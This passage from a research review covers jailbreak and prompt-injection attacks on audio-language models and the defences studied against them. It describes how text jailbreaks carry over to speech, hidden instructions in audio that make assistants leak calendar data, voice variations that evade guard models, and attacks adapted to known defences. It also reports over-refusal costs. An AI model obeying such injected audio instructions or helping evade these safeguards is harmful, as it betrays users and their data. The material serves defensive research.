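| Qwen3-Omni | 0.88, 0.83 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.74 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.83, 0.35 | 0.94, 0.33 | 0.68, 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.75, 0.62 | 0.80, 0.69 |

Persuasion carried over almost completely on four of the five models. The disguised tasks lost more because they depend on brackets, line breaks and other formatting that a synthesiser drops or reads out inconsistently. An earlier version of the paper estimated the divergence for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at 0.02 for persuasion, 0.22 for discovered strategies and 3.33 for disguised tasks, the same order as the losses. For InteractiveOmni, all three estimates were above 3.

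The estimates support the trend, but they don't guarantee that the bound holds. Chen, Yu and colleagues reduced each representation to 15 numbers and trained a simple classifier to tell speech from text. This reduction can only hide differences, so the true divergence may be larger. The models also differ in much more than alignment. InteractiveOmni's answers to spoken persuasion lacked a standard refusal phrase 96 per cent of the time, yet their average harmfulness was only 0.35. The model may have interpreted the spoken requests less accurately, in which case its lower scores are weak evidence of how well its safety training works.

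Some causal evidence comes from a related problem, the transfer of jailbreaks between separate models. Angell and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that training one model to imitate another on harmless material made their representations more alike, and that more jailbreaks then transferred. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than those written in a cipher, much as persuasion survived the change to speech better than code did. Nobody has shown the same effect within a single model by varying how closely its text and audio representations align.

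The comparison also included an attack that uses both channels without gradients. It leaves a harmful word out of the typed request and supplies it in the recording, so a filter that checked each channel separately might find nothing wrong with either. This attack averaged 0.62, compared with 0.72 for spoken persuasion and 0.82 for typed persuasion. The joint attacks people have built so far may well be weaker than single-channel ones, even though the best possible joint attack would be at least as strong as the best single-channel attack.

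### The same representations carry refusals

The bound limits the gap between speech and text in both directions. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2 per cent of typed requests and δ is 0.02, it gives them to at most 12 per cent of the spoken versions. Closer alignment makes a model behave in speech more as it does in text. This improves safety when speech is the weaker channel, but it also helps text jailbreaks work in speech when they would otherwise have failed. Closer alignment may be why the newer models in VoxSafeBench refused plain requests about equally often in speech and text.

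A developer who wants a voice assistant to understand speech as well as text can't easily stop text jailbreaks from carrying over to speech. Keeping the representations of speech and text separate would block some of them, but would probably also weaken comprehension and the refusals learned from text. Repairing a weakness in text looks more promising, since the repair should carry over to speech for the same reason the jailbreak did. Chen, Yu and colleagues also derive this result, but leave testing it to others.

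They also point out that an attacker can deliberately break the alignment with a computed change to the sound. The bound applies to spoken versions of text, so it doesn't cover a perturbation that gives the recording an unusual representation. A well-aligned model might then have all the weaknesses of its text channel as well as those of its encoder. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that models with almost perfect safety in text failed when the request arrived in an altered picture or, less often, in altered audio.

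### What nobody can yet guarantee

A certified bound is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's decision. Separate bounds for text and audio don't rule out a successful joint attack. In the example with the refusal score, one could prove that neither a text change nor an audio change alone lowers the score by more than 0.6, and the joint attack would still succeed. A joint bound would have to limit the effect of the audio for every permitted text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>64</sup> possible strings of 16 words, too many to check one by one. Neither Krishnan and colleagues nor Hussain and colleagues offer a joint bound, and it is unknown how large a joint change their models could withstand.

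It is also unclear which channel a model should follow when two conflict. Giving typed text priority doesn't help when the user's instruction is spoken. Trusting the most confident interpretation would have failed in *SoundBreak*. Letting any channel trigger a refusal would be safer but would block more legitimate users. If each of three channels wrongly triggered a refusal on 5 per cent of harmless requests, independently of the others, the model would refuse about 14 per cent of them.

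Hussain and colleagues recommend checking whether the channels are consistent. To do this, a model must first recognise that a voice, a face and a name in the text belong to the same person. *Cross-Modal Coreference Alignment* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) describes this kind of matching as an overlooked weakness of omni models. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 60,000 multiple-choice questions for measuring whether models reason consistently across text, images and sound. Such a test can reveal a preference for one channel, but it can't determine which channel to trust during an attack.

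Each added encoder multiplies the number of cases to test. With *k* kinds of attack per channel and the option of leaving a channel alone, *n* channels give (*k* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 combinations. Five kinds of attack give 35 combinations for text and audio, 215 if pictures are added, and 1,295 if video is added too. Testing every pair of channels can still miss attacks that need three. Suppose a model refuses while its refusal score is above 0, the score starts at 1, and an attack on each of three channels lowers it by 0.4. Any two attacks leave the score at 0.2, so the model refuses, but all three push it below 0 and the model answers. Each combination also needs its own search for the strongest attack, and in experiments by Krishnan and colleagues, neither the joint search nor the one that took less computation reliably found it.

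## Defences and what they cost

Developers can defend an audio-language model by screening recordings, cleaning them, changing the model's internal calculations, training it differently or limiting what it may do. Many of these defences work well against the attacks their designers tried, but an attacker who prepares for a defence can often weaken it. Defences can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, understand speech less well or respond more slowly.

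### A guard model and a written warning

Feng and colleagues repeated their attacks on ten open models with each of two defences in place. The first was VoiceShield, a guard model built on Whisper that classifies the recording directly. When VoiceShield blocks a request, the user hears a fixed refusal and the audio-language model never receives the recording. The second was a defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones.

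The table gives attack success rates, with the benign refusal rate in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain speech) | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Text jailbreak, read aloud | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| Fictional role for the model | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Harmless material around the request | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Voice and language, best of 20 | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
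| Processed recording, best of 20 | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| Average of the six rows | 0.245 | 0.165 | 0.064 |
| Benign refusal rate | 0.171 | 0.307 | 0.461 |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the text jailbreaks, which are easy to recognise because they openly tell the model to ignore its rules. It did little when the attacker surrounded the request with harmless material, probably because most of the input was then harmless. The defensive prompt lowered the average success rate of every attack, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

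The guard and the prompt raised benign refusal by about the same amount relative to the protection they gave, although Feng and colleagues call the guard more precise. The guard, VoiceShield, lowered average attack success by 8.0 percentage points and raised benign refusal by 13.6, or 1.7 points of refusal for each point of protection. The prompt lowered attack success by 18.1 points and raised refusal by 29.0, a ratio of 1.6.

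The prompt raised benign refusal rates much more in some models than in others. Audio Flamingo 3's average attack success fell from 0.260 to 0.010, but its benign refusal rate rose from 0.06 to 0.53. MiDashengLM's attack success fell from 0.320 to 0.107, while its benign refusal rate rose only from 0.05 to 0.14. In a few cases, the prompt made attacks more successful. Of the 100 requests surrounded by harmless material, Voxtral-Small gave harmful answers to 39 without the prompt and 50 with it. Developers therefore need to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

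These benign refusal rates would be lower in everyday use, because the harmless requests came from a safety test and many touch on sensitive subjects. Lin and colleagues measured the difference when they adapted FSD, a defensive prompt written for image models, to Qwen2-Audio. The prompt raised refusals of harmless requests worded like harmful ones from 21.6 to 63.6 per cent, but raised refusals in a general audio test only from 1.23 to 2.64 per cent. Most users would hardly notice the change, but someone asking how to obtain an official bank statement might, because the request resembles one about forging a statement.

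VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware. That is a noticeable delay for a voice product meant to reply within a third of a second, unless VoiceShield runs while the model prepares its answer. Blocking a request early also saves time, because the model doesn't have to write a refusal.

A developer can instead transcribe the speech and pass the transcript to a text guard. This uses the larger body of work on text safety, but the transcript leaves out the voice, and the quiet perturbations that Gupta and colleagues computed didn't change the transcript. Among newer guards, SALMONN-Guard examines audio and text together, according to Feng and colleagues. AudioGuard, from a team that includes two of the researchers behind *AdvWave*, aims to protect against a range of attackers. The comparison included neither guard, so the results for VoiceShield don't show how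 well they would perform.

### Why altered voices got past the guard

VoiceShield reduced the average success rate of the voice and language variations only from 0.458 to 0.441, and even that drop may not be real. With the guard in place, the measured rate rose by one or two percentage points on three of the ten models. A guard that only blocks requests can't cause a rise, so the measurements must vary by about as much as the average drop.

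One reason for the failure is that the attacker needs only one of 20 versions to get through. Suppose that *s* of the versions would draw a harmful answer from the unprotected model, and that the guard blocks each of them independently with probability *b*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-b^{\,s} .$$

A guard that blocks half of the versions of a request would halve the success rate of an attacker who tries only one. If five versions would work without the guard, and its decisions were independent, at least one would get past it 97 per cent of the time. The decisions aren't independent, since the guard may block every version of a very obvious request, but having many tries still favours the attacker.

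The number of tries can't be the whole explanation, because the processed recordings also came in 20 versions. VoiceShield reduced the success of the processed recordings by 15 per cent, but that of the voice variations by only 4 per cent. The processed recordings were all in English, while most of the voice variations were in other languages. A guard that recognises harmful requests less well in those languages would produce this pattern. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard doesn't cover the range of voices an attacker can search, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of voice from that of language.

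The defensive prompt did much better here, reducing attack success to 0.098. It acts on the audio-language model, which had evidently processed these requests well enough to answer them. A guard has to be able to process every language and accent that the protected model can, or an attacker can use one that the guard can't.

### Cleaning the recording

A computed perturbation depends on many small changes working together, so a developer can try to disrupt it by adding random noise or applying noise reduction, but both also affect the speech. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage to Qwen2-Audio's performance on recordings of people reading aloud and on a general test of spoken conversation, sounds and music. The table includes some versions of the paper's own method, patching, which replaces some of the model's activations.

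| Defence | Words wrong, clear speech (%) | Words wrong, harder speech (%) | Chat score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 5.25 | 6.77 |
| Noise reduction | 3.40 | 6.80 | 6.28 |
| White noise, quietest | 7.25 | 21.30 | 5.96 |
| White noise, loudest | 27.88 | 58.10 | 5.25 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 2.86 | 6.27 | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 3.15 | 5.89 | 6.80 |

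Even the quietest noise quadrupled the errors on harder speech. People with unfamiliar accents or poor microphones would probably suffer most, since their speech is already harder to recognise.

Noise reduction was much less harmful and stopped nearly all the attacks, raising the share of altered recordings that received a safe response from 20.5 to 99.2 per cent. However, the attackers had computed their perturbations without noise reduction in place. Compression also removed many faint perturbations until attackers planned for it.

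The WaveGuard detector flags a recording if processing it changes the transcript. It assumes that small distortions disrupt an adversarial perturbation but leave the transcript of ordinary speech unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested it on AudioHijack, their method for hiding instructions in a recording's echo. They processed the recordings with coarser rounding, resampling, filtering and a method that rebuilds speech from a simple model of the voice. Because an audio-language model doesn't necessarily produce a transcript, they compared its next-token probabilities before and after processing.

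The researchers judged detectors by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random altered recording looks more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. All four distortions scored below 0.6, probably because they left the attacker's echo largely intact. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, scoring 0.71 to 0.85. But when the researchers set the threshold so that misses and false alarms were equally common, both rates were between 21 and 36 per cent.

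### Adding a protective sound

ALMGuard uses the attacker's technique for defence. According to Feng and colleagues' survey, ALMGuard adds a computed change to selected frequency bands of the spectrogram, chosen to activate the model's existing safety behaviour while barely affecting the meaning. The defender looks for a single change to add to every recording that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests but still rarely refuse harmless ones.

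ALMGuard requires no retraining, and adding a fixed pattern to a spectrogram takes almost no time. But the defender must first compute the pattern from the model, and the pattern can only activate safety behaviour that the model has already learned. It would be of little use against a hidden instruction to forward an email, which the model may have no tendency to refuse. An attacker who knew the pattern could also include it when computing the attack. Feng and colleagues didn't test ALMGuard, so its benefits and drawbacks aren't directly comparable with those of VoiceShield or the defensive prompt.

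### Repairing the model's activations

SPIRIT is based on the idea that a perturbation does most of its work through a small number of sensitive neurons. For each neuron, Djanibekov and colleagues measured the average difference between its activations for the clean recording and for the altered one:

$$d=\frac{|b_1-a_1|+|b_2-a_2|+\dots+|b_T-a_T|}{T} ,$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub> and *b*<sub>t</sub> are the neuron's activations at position *t* of the clean and the altered recording, and *T* is the number of positions. They then took the neurons with the largest differences and replaced their activations with the clean values. If a neuron's activation was 0.2 for the clean recording and 1.7 for the altered one, for example, the defence would set it back to 0.2.

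They also tried setting these activations to zero or adding a constant to them. Adding a constant to just 0.1 per cent of the encoder's neurons made the model look very safe, but it then got 85.93 per cent of the words wrong in clear speech. The safety score was misleading because the researchers counted a response as safe unless it contained certain signs of compliance, so irrelevant answers from a model that no longer understood speech also counted. The chat score fell only from 6.77 to 5.97, so a fairly good chat score doesn't guarantee that a model still understands speech.

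Patching the language model gave the best overall result. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from the researchers' university in Abu Dhabi, says that patching stopped nearly 99 per cent of attacks and kept the chat score at 6.80 to 6.83. These figures come from different versions of the defence, so they don't show that one version achieves both. In the safety test, the researchers took the replacement values from the original recording, before the attacker had altered it, which a real defender wouldn't have. In the tests of usefulness, they took the values from a recording cleaned by noise reduction, as a real defender would have to.

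The safety figure therefore shows what patching could do with perfect information. Noise reduction alone stopped 99.2 per cent of the same attacks, which left patching almost no room to improve safety. Patching's main advantage is its higher chat score. Speech recognition was about as good as with noise reduction alone, somewhat better or worse depending on how many neurons the researchers replaced.

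The method also takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary reply, plus the computation for noise reduction. If an ordinary reply took 0.3 seconds, all of it spent running the model, a defended reply would take at least 0.9 seconds. MBZUAI suggests switching the defence on only when risk is high, but that requires a separate way to detect the risk.

### Steering the model towards refusal

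When Lin and colleagues tried to steer Qwen2-Audio, the vector that worked was the one derived from written refusals, and SARSteer starts from it. They played the model a harmful request twice, once with its normal written instruction and once with a sentence of refusal added. They then subtracted the average activations of the first run from those of the second to get a vector *v* that points towards refusal.

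Adding *v* to the model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests, but also some harmless ones. To reduce this side effect, Lin and colleagues found the ten directions in which the activations for harmless requests vary most. If the columns of a matrix *U* hold these directions, the vector they actually use is

$$v_\perp=(I-UU^{\mathsf T})\,v ,$$

which is *v* with any movement along those directions removed (*I* is the identity matrix). In two dimensions, if *v* were (3, 4) and harmless requests varied only along the first axis, *v*<sub>⊥</sub> would be (0, 4). The model adds a small multiple of this vector at each step of its answer.

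Lin and colleagues judged the result partly by a balanced refusal rate, which isn't the same as the benign refusal rate:

$$\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{harmful}}+1-R_{\text{harmless}}\big) ,$$

where the two *R*s are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses. Higher is better, and a model that refuses everything scores 50 per cent, as does one that refuses nothing. The table compares SARSteer with two defensive prompts on 250 pairs of spoken requests, one harmful and one harmless with similar wording. All figures are percentages.

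| Defence | Qwen2-Audio, attack success | Qwen2-Audio, balanced refusal | Kimi-Audio, attack success | Kimi-Audio, balanced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 70.2 | 15.6 | 61.4 |
| AdaShield prompt | 30.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| FSD prompt | 12.0 | 63.2 | 19.6 | 61.2 |
| SARSteer | 10.8 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 88.8 |

AdaShield stopped every attack on Kimi-Audio, but its balanced refusal rate was close to that of a model that refuses everything. SARSteer was the only one of the three that lowered attack success and improved the balance on both models. It hardly changed their scores on a general audio test, and adding its vector takes very little time. SARSteer requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

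SARSteer's protection against jailbreaks is weaker. On recordings that other researchers had altered to get past safeguards, it lowered the attack success rate from 48.8 to 18.0 per cent for Qwen2-Audio and from 17 to 11 per cent for Kimi-Audio. The steering vector also separates harmful from harmless requests only moderately. The effect size that Lin and colleagues report implies that, if the distributions are normal, the activations for a random harmful request would align with the vector more closely than those for a random harmless one about 63 per cent of the time.

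Both methods mainly address jailbreaks. For prompt injection, Feng and colleagues' survey describes ARGUS, which trains a classifier on a model's activations and uses the classifier's decision boundary to find a steering direction. This suits prompt injection better, because the victim wants the assistant to ignore the attacker and finish a requested summary rather than refuse to write it.

### Training on attacks

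Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. For each example, the developer first computes a perturbation that makes the model fail, then adjusts the model to respond correctly despite it:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(M_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big) .$$

Here *w* is the model's weights, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct response to recording *x*<sub>i</sub>, and ℓ measures the error. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Feng and colleagues report that Alexos and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model this way on synthetic harmful requests, which made it safer than ordinary safety training did.

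The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. If finding each perturbation takes ten gradient steps, every training step requires about 11 gradient calculations instead of one. Developers also need suitable data. The survey describes SEA as a less resource-intensive alternative that generates artificial vectors to use in place of the encoder's output, so developers can do safety training without recording harmful speech.

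A model trained on faint perturbations may still fail against louder ones, or against a fictional story told in an ordinary voice. Adversarial training also changes the model's weights, so developers should check that it hasn't weakened the model's refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless recordings sometimes does. In the image experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on attacks greatly reduced errors, but many attacks still worked.

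### Detecting a hijacked model

Chen and colleagues tried to defend Voxtral-Mini against AudioHijack by warning it about injected instructions and giving it one normal and one hijacked example, but for most misbehaviours the attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points. The attackers had designed the recordings to work with many different user requests, and the warning was only more text competing with the recording for the model's attention.

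Another defence had the model check whether its own answer matched what the user had asked for. This caught 28 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of ordinary answers. It was better at spotting plainly malicious replies, but it missed almost every attack that made the model claim it couldn't hear or couldn't help, because such answers look like ordinary failures.

A more successful detector used the model's attention, which AudioHijack draws towards the recording and away from the user's request. In each layer and attention head, the detector subtracts attention to the request from attention to the recording. It summarises the differences in a few numbers and uses a linear boundary to separate attacks from ordinary use. It caught 93 per cent of the attacks (recall), and 98 per cent of its alarms were real (precision).

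This detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the company that runs the model would have to operate it. It can take its measurements only after the model has begun to answer, so an application would have to hold back the reply and any tool calls until the check finished.

### When attacks are rare

A precision of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98 per cent of alarms would be real in ordinary use. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of ordinary recordings that cause a false alarm and *p* the share of recordings that contain an attack, then

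$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)} .$$

If half of the test recordings were attacks, the reported precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.9 per cent. Now suppose the detector screens a million recordings, of which one in 10,000 is an attack. It would catch 93 of the 100 attacks but raise about 19,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

The exact figure depends on how many ordinary recordings the test is assumed to have contained for each attack. With three, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.6 per cent and one alarm in 70 would be real. Most alarms would be false under either assumption. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01 per cent.

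How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm blocked the recording, someone who gave an assistant ten recordings a day would lose about one every five days. If it only made the assistant ask for permission before sending an email, most false alarms would cause no trouble, since most requests for a summary don't involve sending anything.

### Attackers who know the defence

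Researchers often test a defence with attacks that somebody computed before the defence existed. Such a test shows whether the defence disrupts those particular recordings. A real attacker would try to find recordings that work with the defence in place. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the attack's score on the unprotected system and *s*<sub>D</sub> its score on the protected one, and let δ* be the best change for the unprotected system. Then

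$$\max_{\delta}\,s_D(x+\delta)\;\ge\;s_D(x+\delta^{*}) .$$

Testing a defence against an old attack measures how often that attack still succeeds, but a defender needs to know the success rate of an attack designed around the defence, which can be much higher. Suppose a defence removes all sound above 4,000 hertz. It would ruin a perturbation that relied on higher frequencies, so a test with that perturbation would show excellent protection. But an attacker who knew about the filter would put the perturbation below 4,000 hertz, where it would pass through unchanged.

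Attackers can account for many defences when they compute an attack. If noise reduction is a smooth operation, the attacker can compute gradients through it. If it isn't, they can use an approximation, much as Chen and colleagues did for audio tokens. If the defence adds random noise, they can look for a change to the audio that works on average over many random draws, as others did with simulated rooms. These workarounds take more computation and sometimes make the attack louder, so the defences still have some value, but only an experiment can show how much protection remains.

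Djanibekov and colleagues describe their attacker as highly capable because it could compute gradients through the model, and they argue that a defence that stops this attacker will also stop weaker ones. But the attacker computed its recordings for the unpatched model, with no knowledge of the defence, so the result doesn't show how well SPIRIT would work against an attacker who accounted for the patching.

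Lin and colleagues report that SARSteer also withstood computed noise and two text attacks adapted to audio. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the attacks were tuned to exploit weaknesses in the steered model, which adapting a text attack to audio does not ensure.

Chen and colleagues did test their attention detector against an attacker who knew about it. They relaxed the part of the attack that draws the model's attention to the recording, so that the recording would look more like an ordinary one. The attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, while the detector's precision dropped to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69. On the same assumption about the test, the detector's false-alarm rate would be 7.7 per cent. If one recording in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

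Suppose the original attack works 90 per cent of the time and the detector misses 7 per cent of attacks, whether or not they work. About 6 per cent of attempts would then succeed undetected. If the adapted attack works only 80 per cent of the time but the detector misses 31 per cent, about 25 per cent of attempts would succeed undetected, roughly four times as many as before.

Even 0.69 may be too optimistic, because the researchers only varied how strongly the attack influenced the model's attention. An attacker could instead include the detector's score in the quantity the attack minimises.

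A useful test would therefore give attackers access to the defence, let them search for new attacks and report how much effort they spent. It would also measure how often the system refuses harmless requests under the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could make the system refuse nearly everything during the attack test, then loosen it for the usefulness test. Feng and colleagues partly met this standard by requiring each defence to stop all 20 versions of an attack, but they chose those versions without looking at how the defence responded.

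### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

A hijacked model can write a command to send an email, but other software has to carry it out. That software can refuse the command without detecting the attack. Chen and colleagues didn't test such limits, so the argument for them is based on how the software works, not on measured success rates.

The simplest limit is to connect only the tools a task needs. An assistant that summarises recordings from strangers doesn't need email or a calendar. The attack that sent the victim's appointments to an outsider required one tool that could read private information and another that could send it out, so removing either would have stopped it. However, the developer has to consider every tool that can send data out. Web searches also send text to another company, so a hijacked model could put an appointment in a search query.

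If the assistant does need a tool, the application can restrict it, for example by allowing emails only to existing contacts, downloads only from approved sites or payments only below a fixed amount. These rules have to be in the software that runs the tool, because a rule in the model's written instructions would be as easy to override as the warning that failed against AudioHijack.

Confirmation works only if the application requires it. Voxtral-Mini itself asked for confirmation before emailing the calendar, which hindered AudioHijack but didn't stop it. The application should also show the actual recipient and content of the message, because a hijacked model could describe them falsely. A tap on the screen is safer than a spoken "yes", which an attacker could include in the recording.

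Asking users to confirm actions does not stop every attack, because users sometimes approve commands without reading them. If a hijack produces the attacker's command 95 per cent of the time and the user approves one in five such commands unread, the attack still succeeds 19 per cent of the time. Asking about every action makes careless approval more likely, so it is better to ask only about actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo. Even this is inconvenient for someone who uses a voice assistant because their hands are busy.

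Telling a model to treat recordings as data is not enough. One approach is to give the recording to a model that has no tools and show its summary to the user. If a second model with tools then reads the summary, the attacker's instruction could reach it as text. The application can prevent this by passing on only a restricted result, such as a date or one of ten labels. An attacker could still cause a wrong date or label, but could not dictate an email. A general voice assistant can't rely entirely on this defence, because it has to take instructions from speech.

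None of these limits stops a jailbreak in which the answer itself is harmful, or an injection that makes the assistant state something false or read out a phishing link. A guard model that checks the answer can help with openly harmful text, regardless of how the audio attack produced it. In live speech, the guard model has to work quickly because the user may hear the first words before the assistant has finished generating the sentence.
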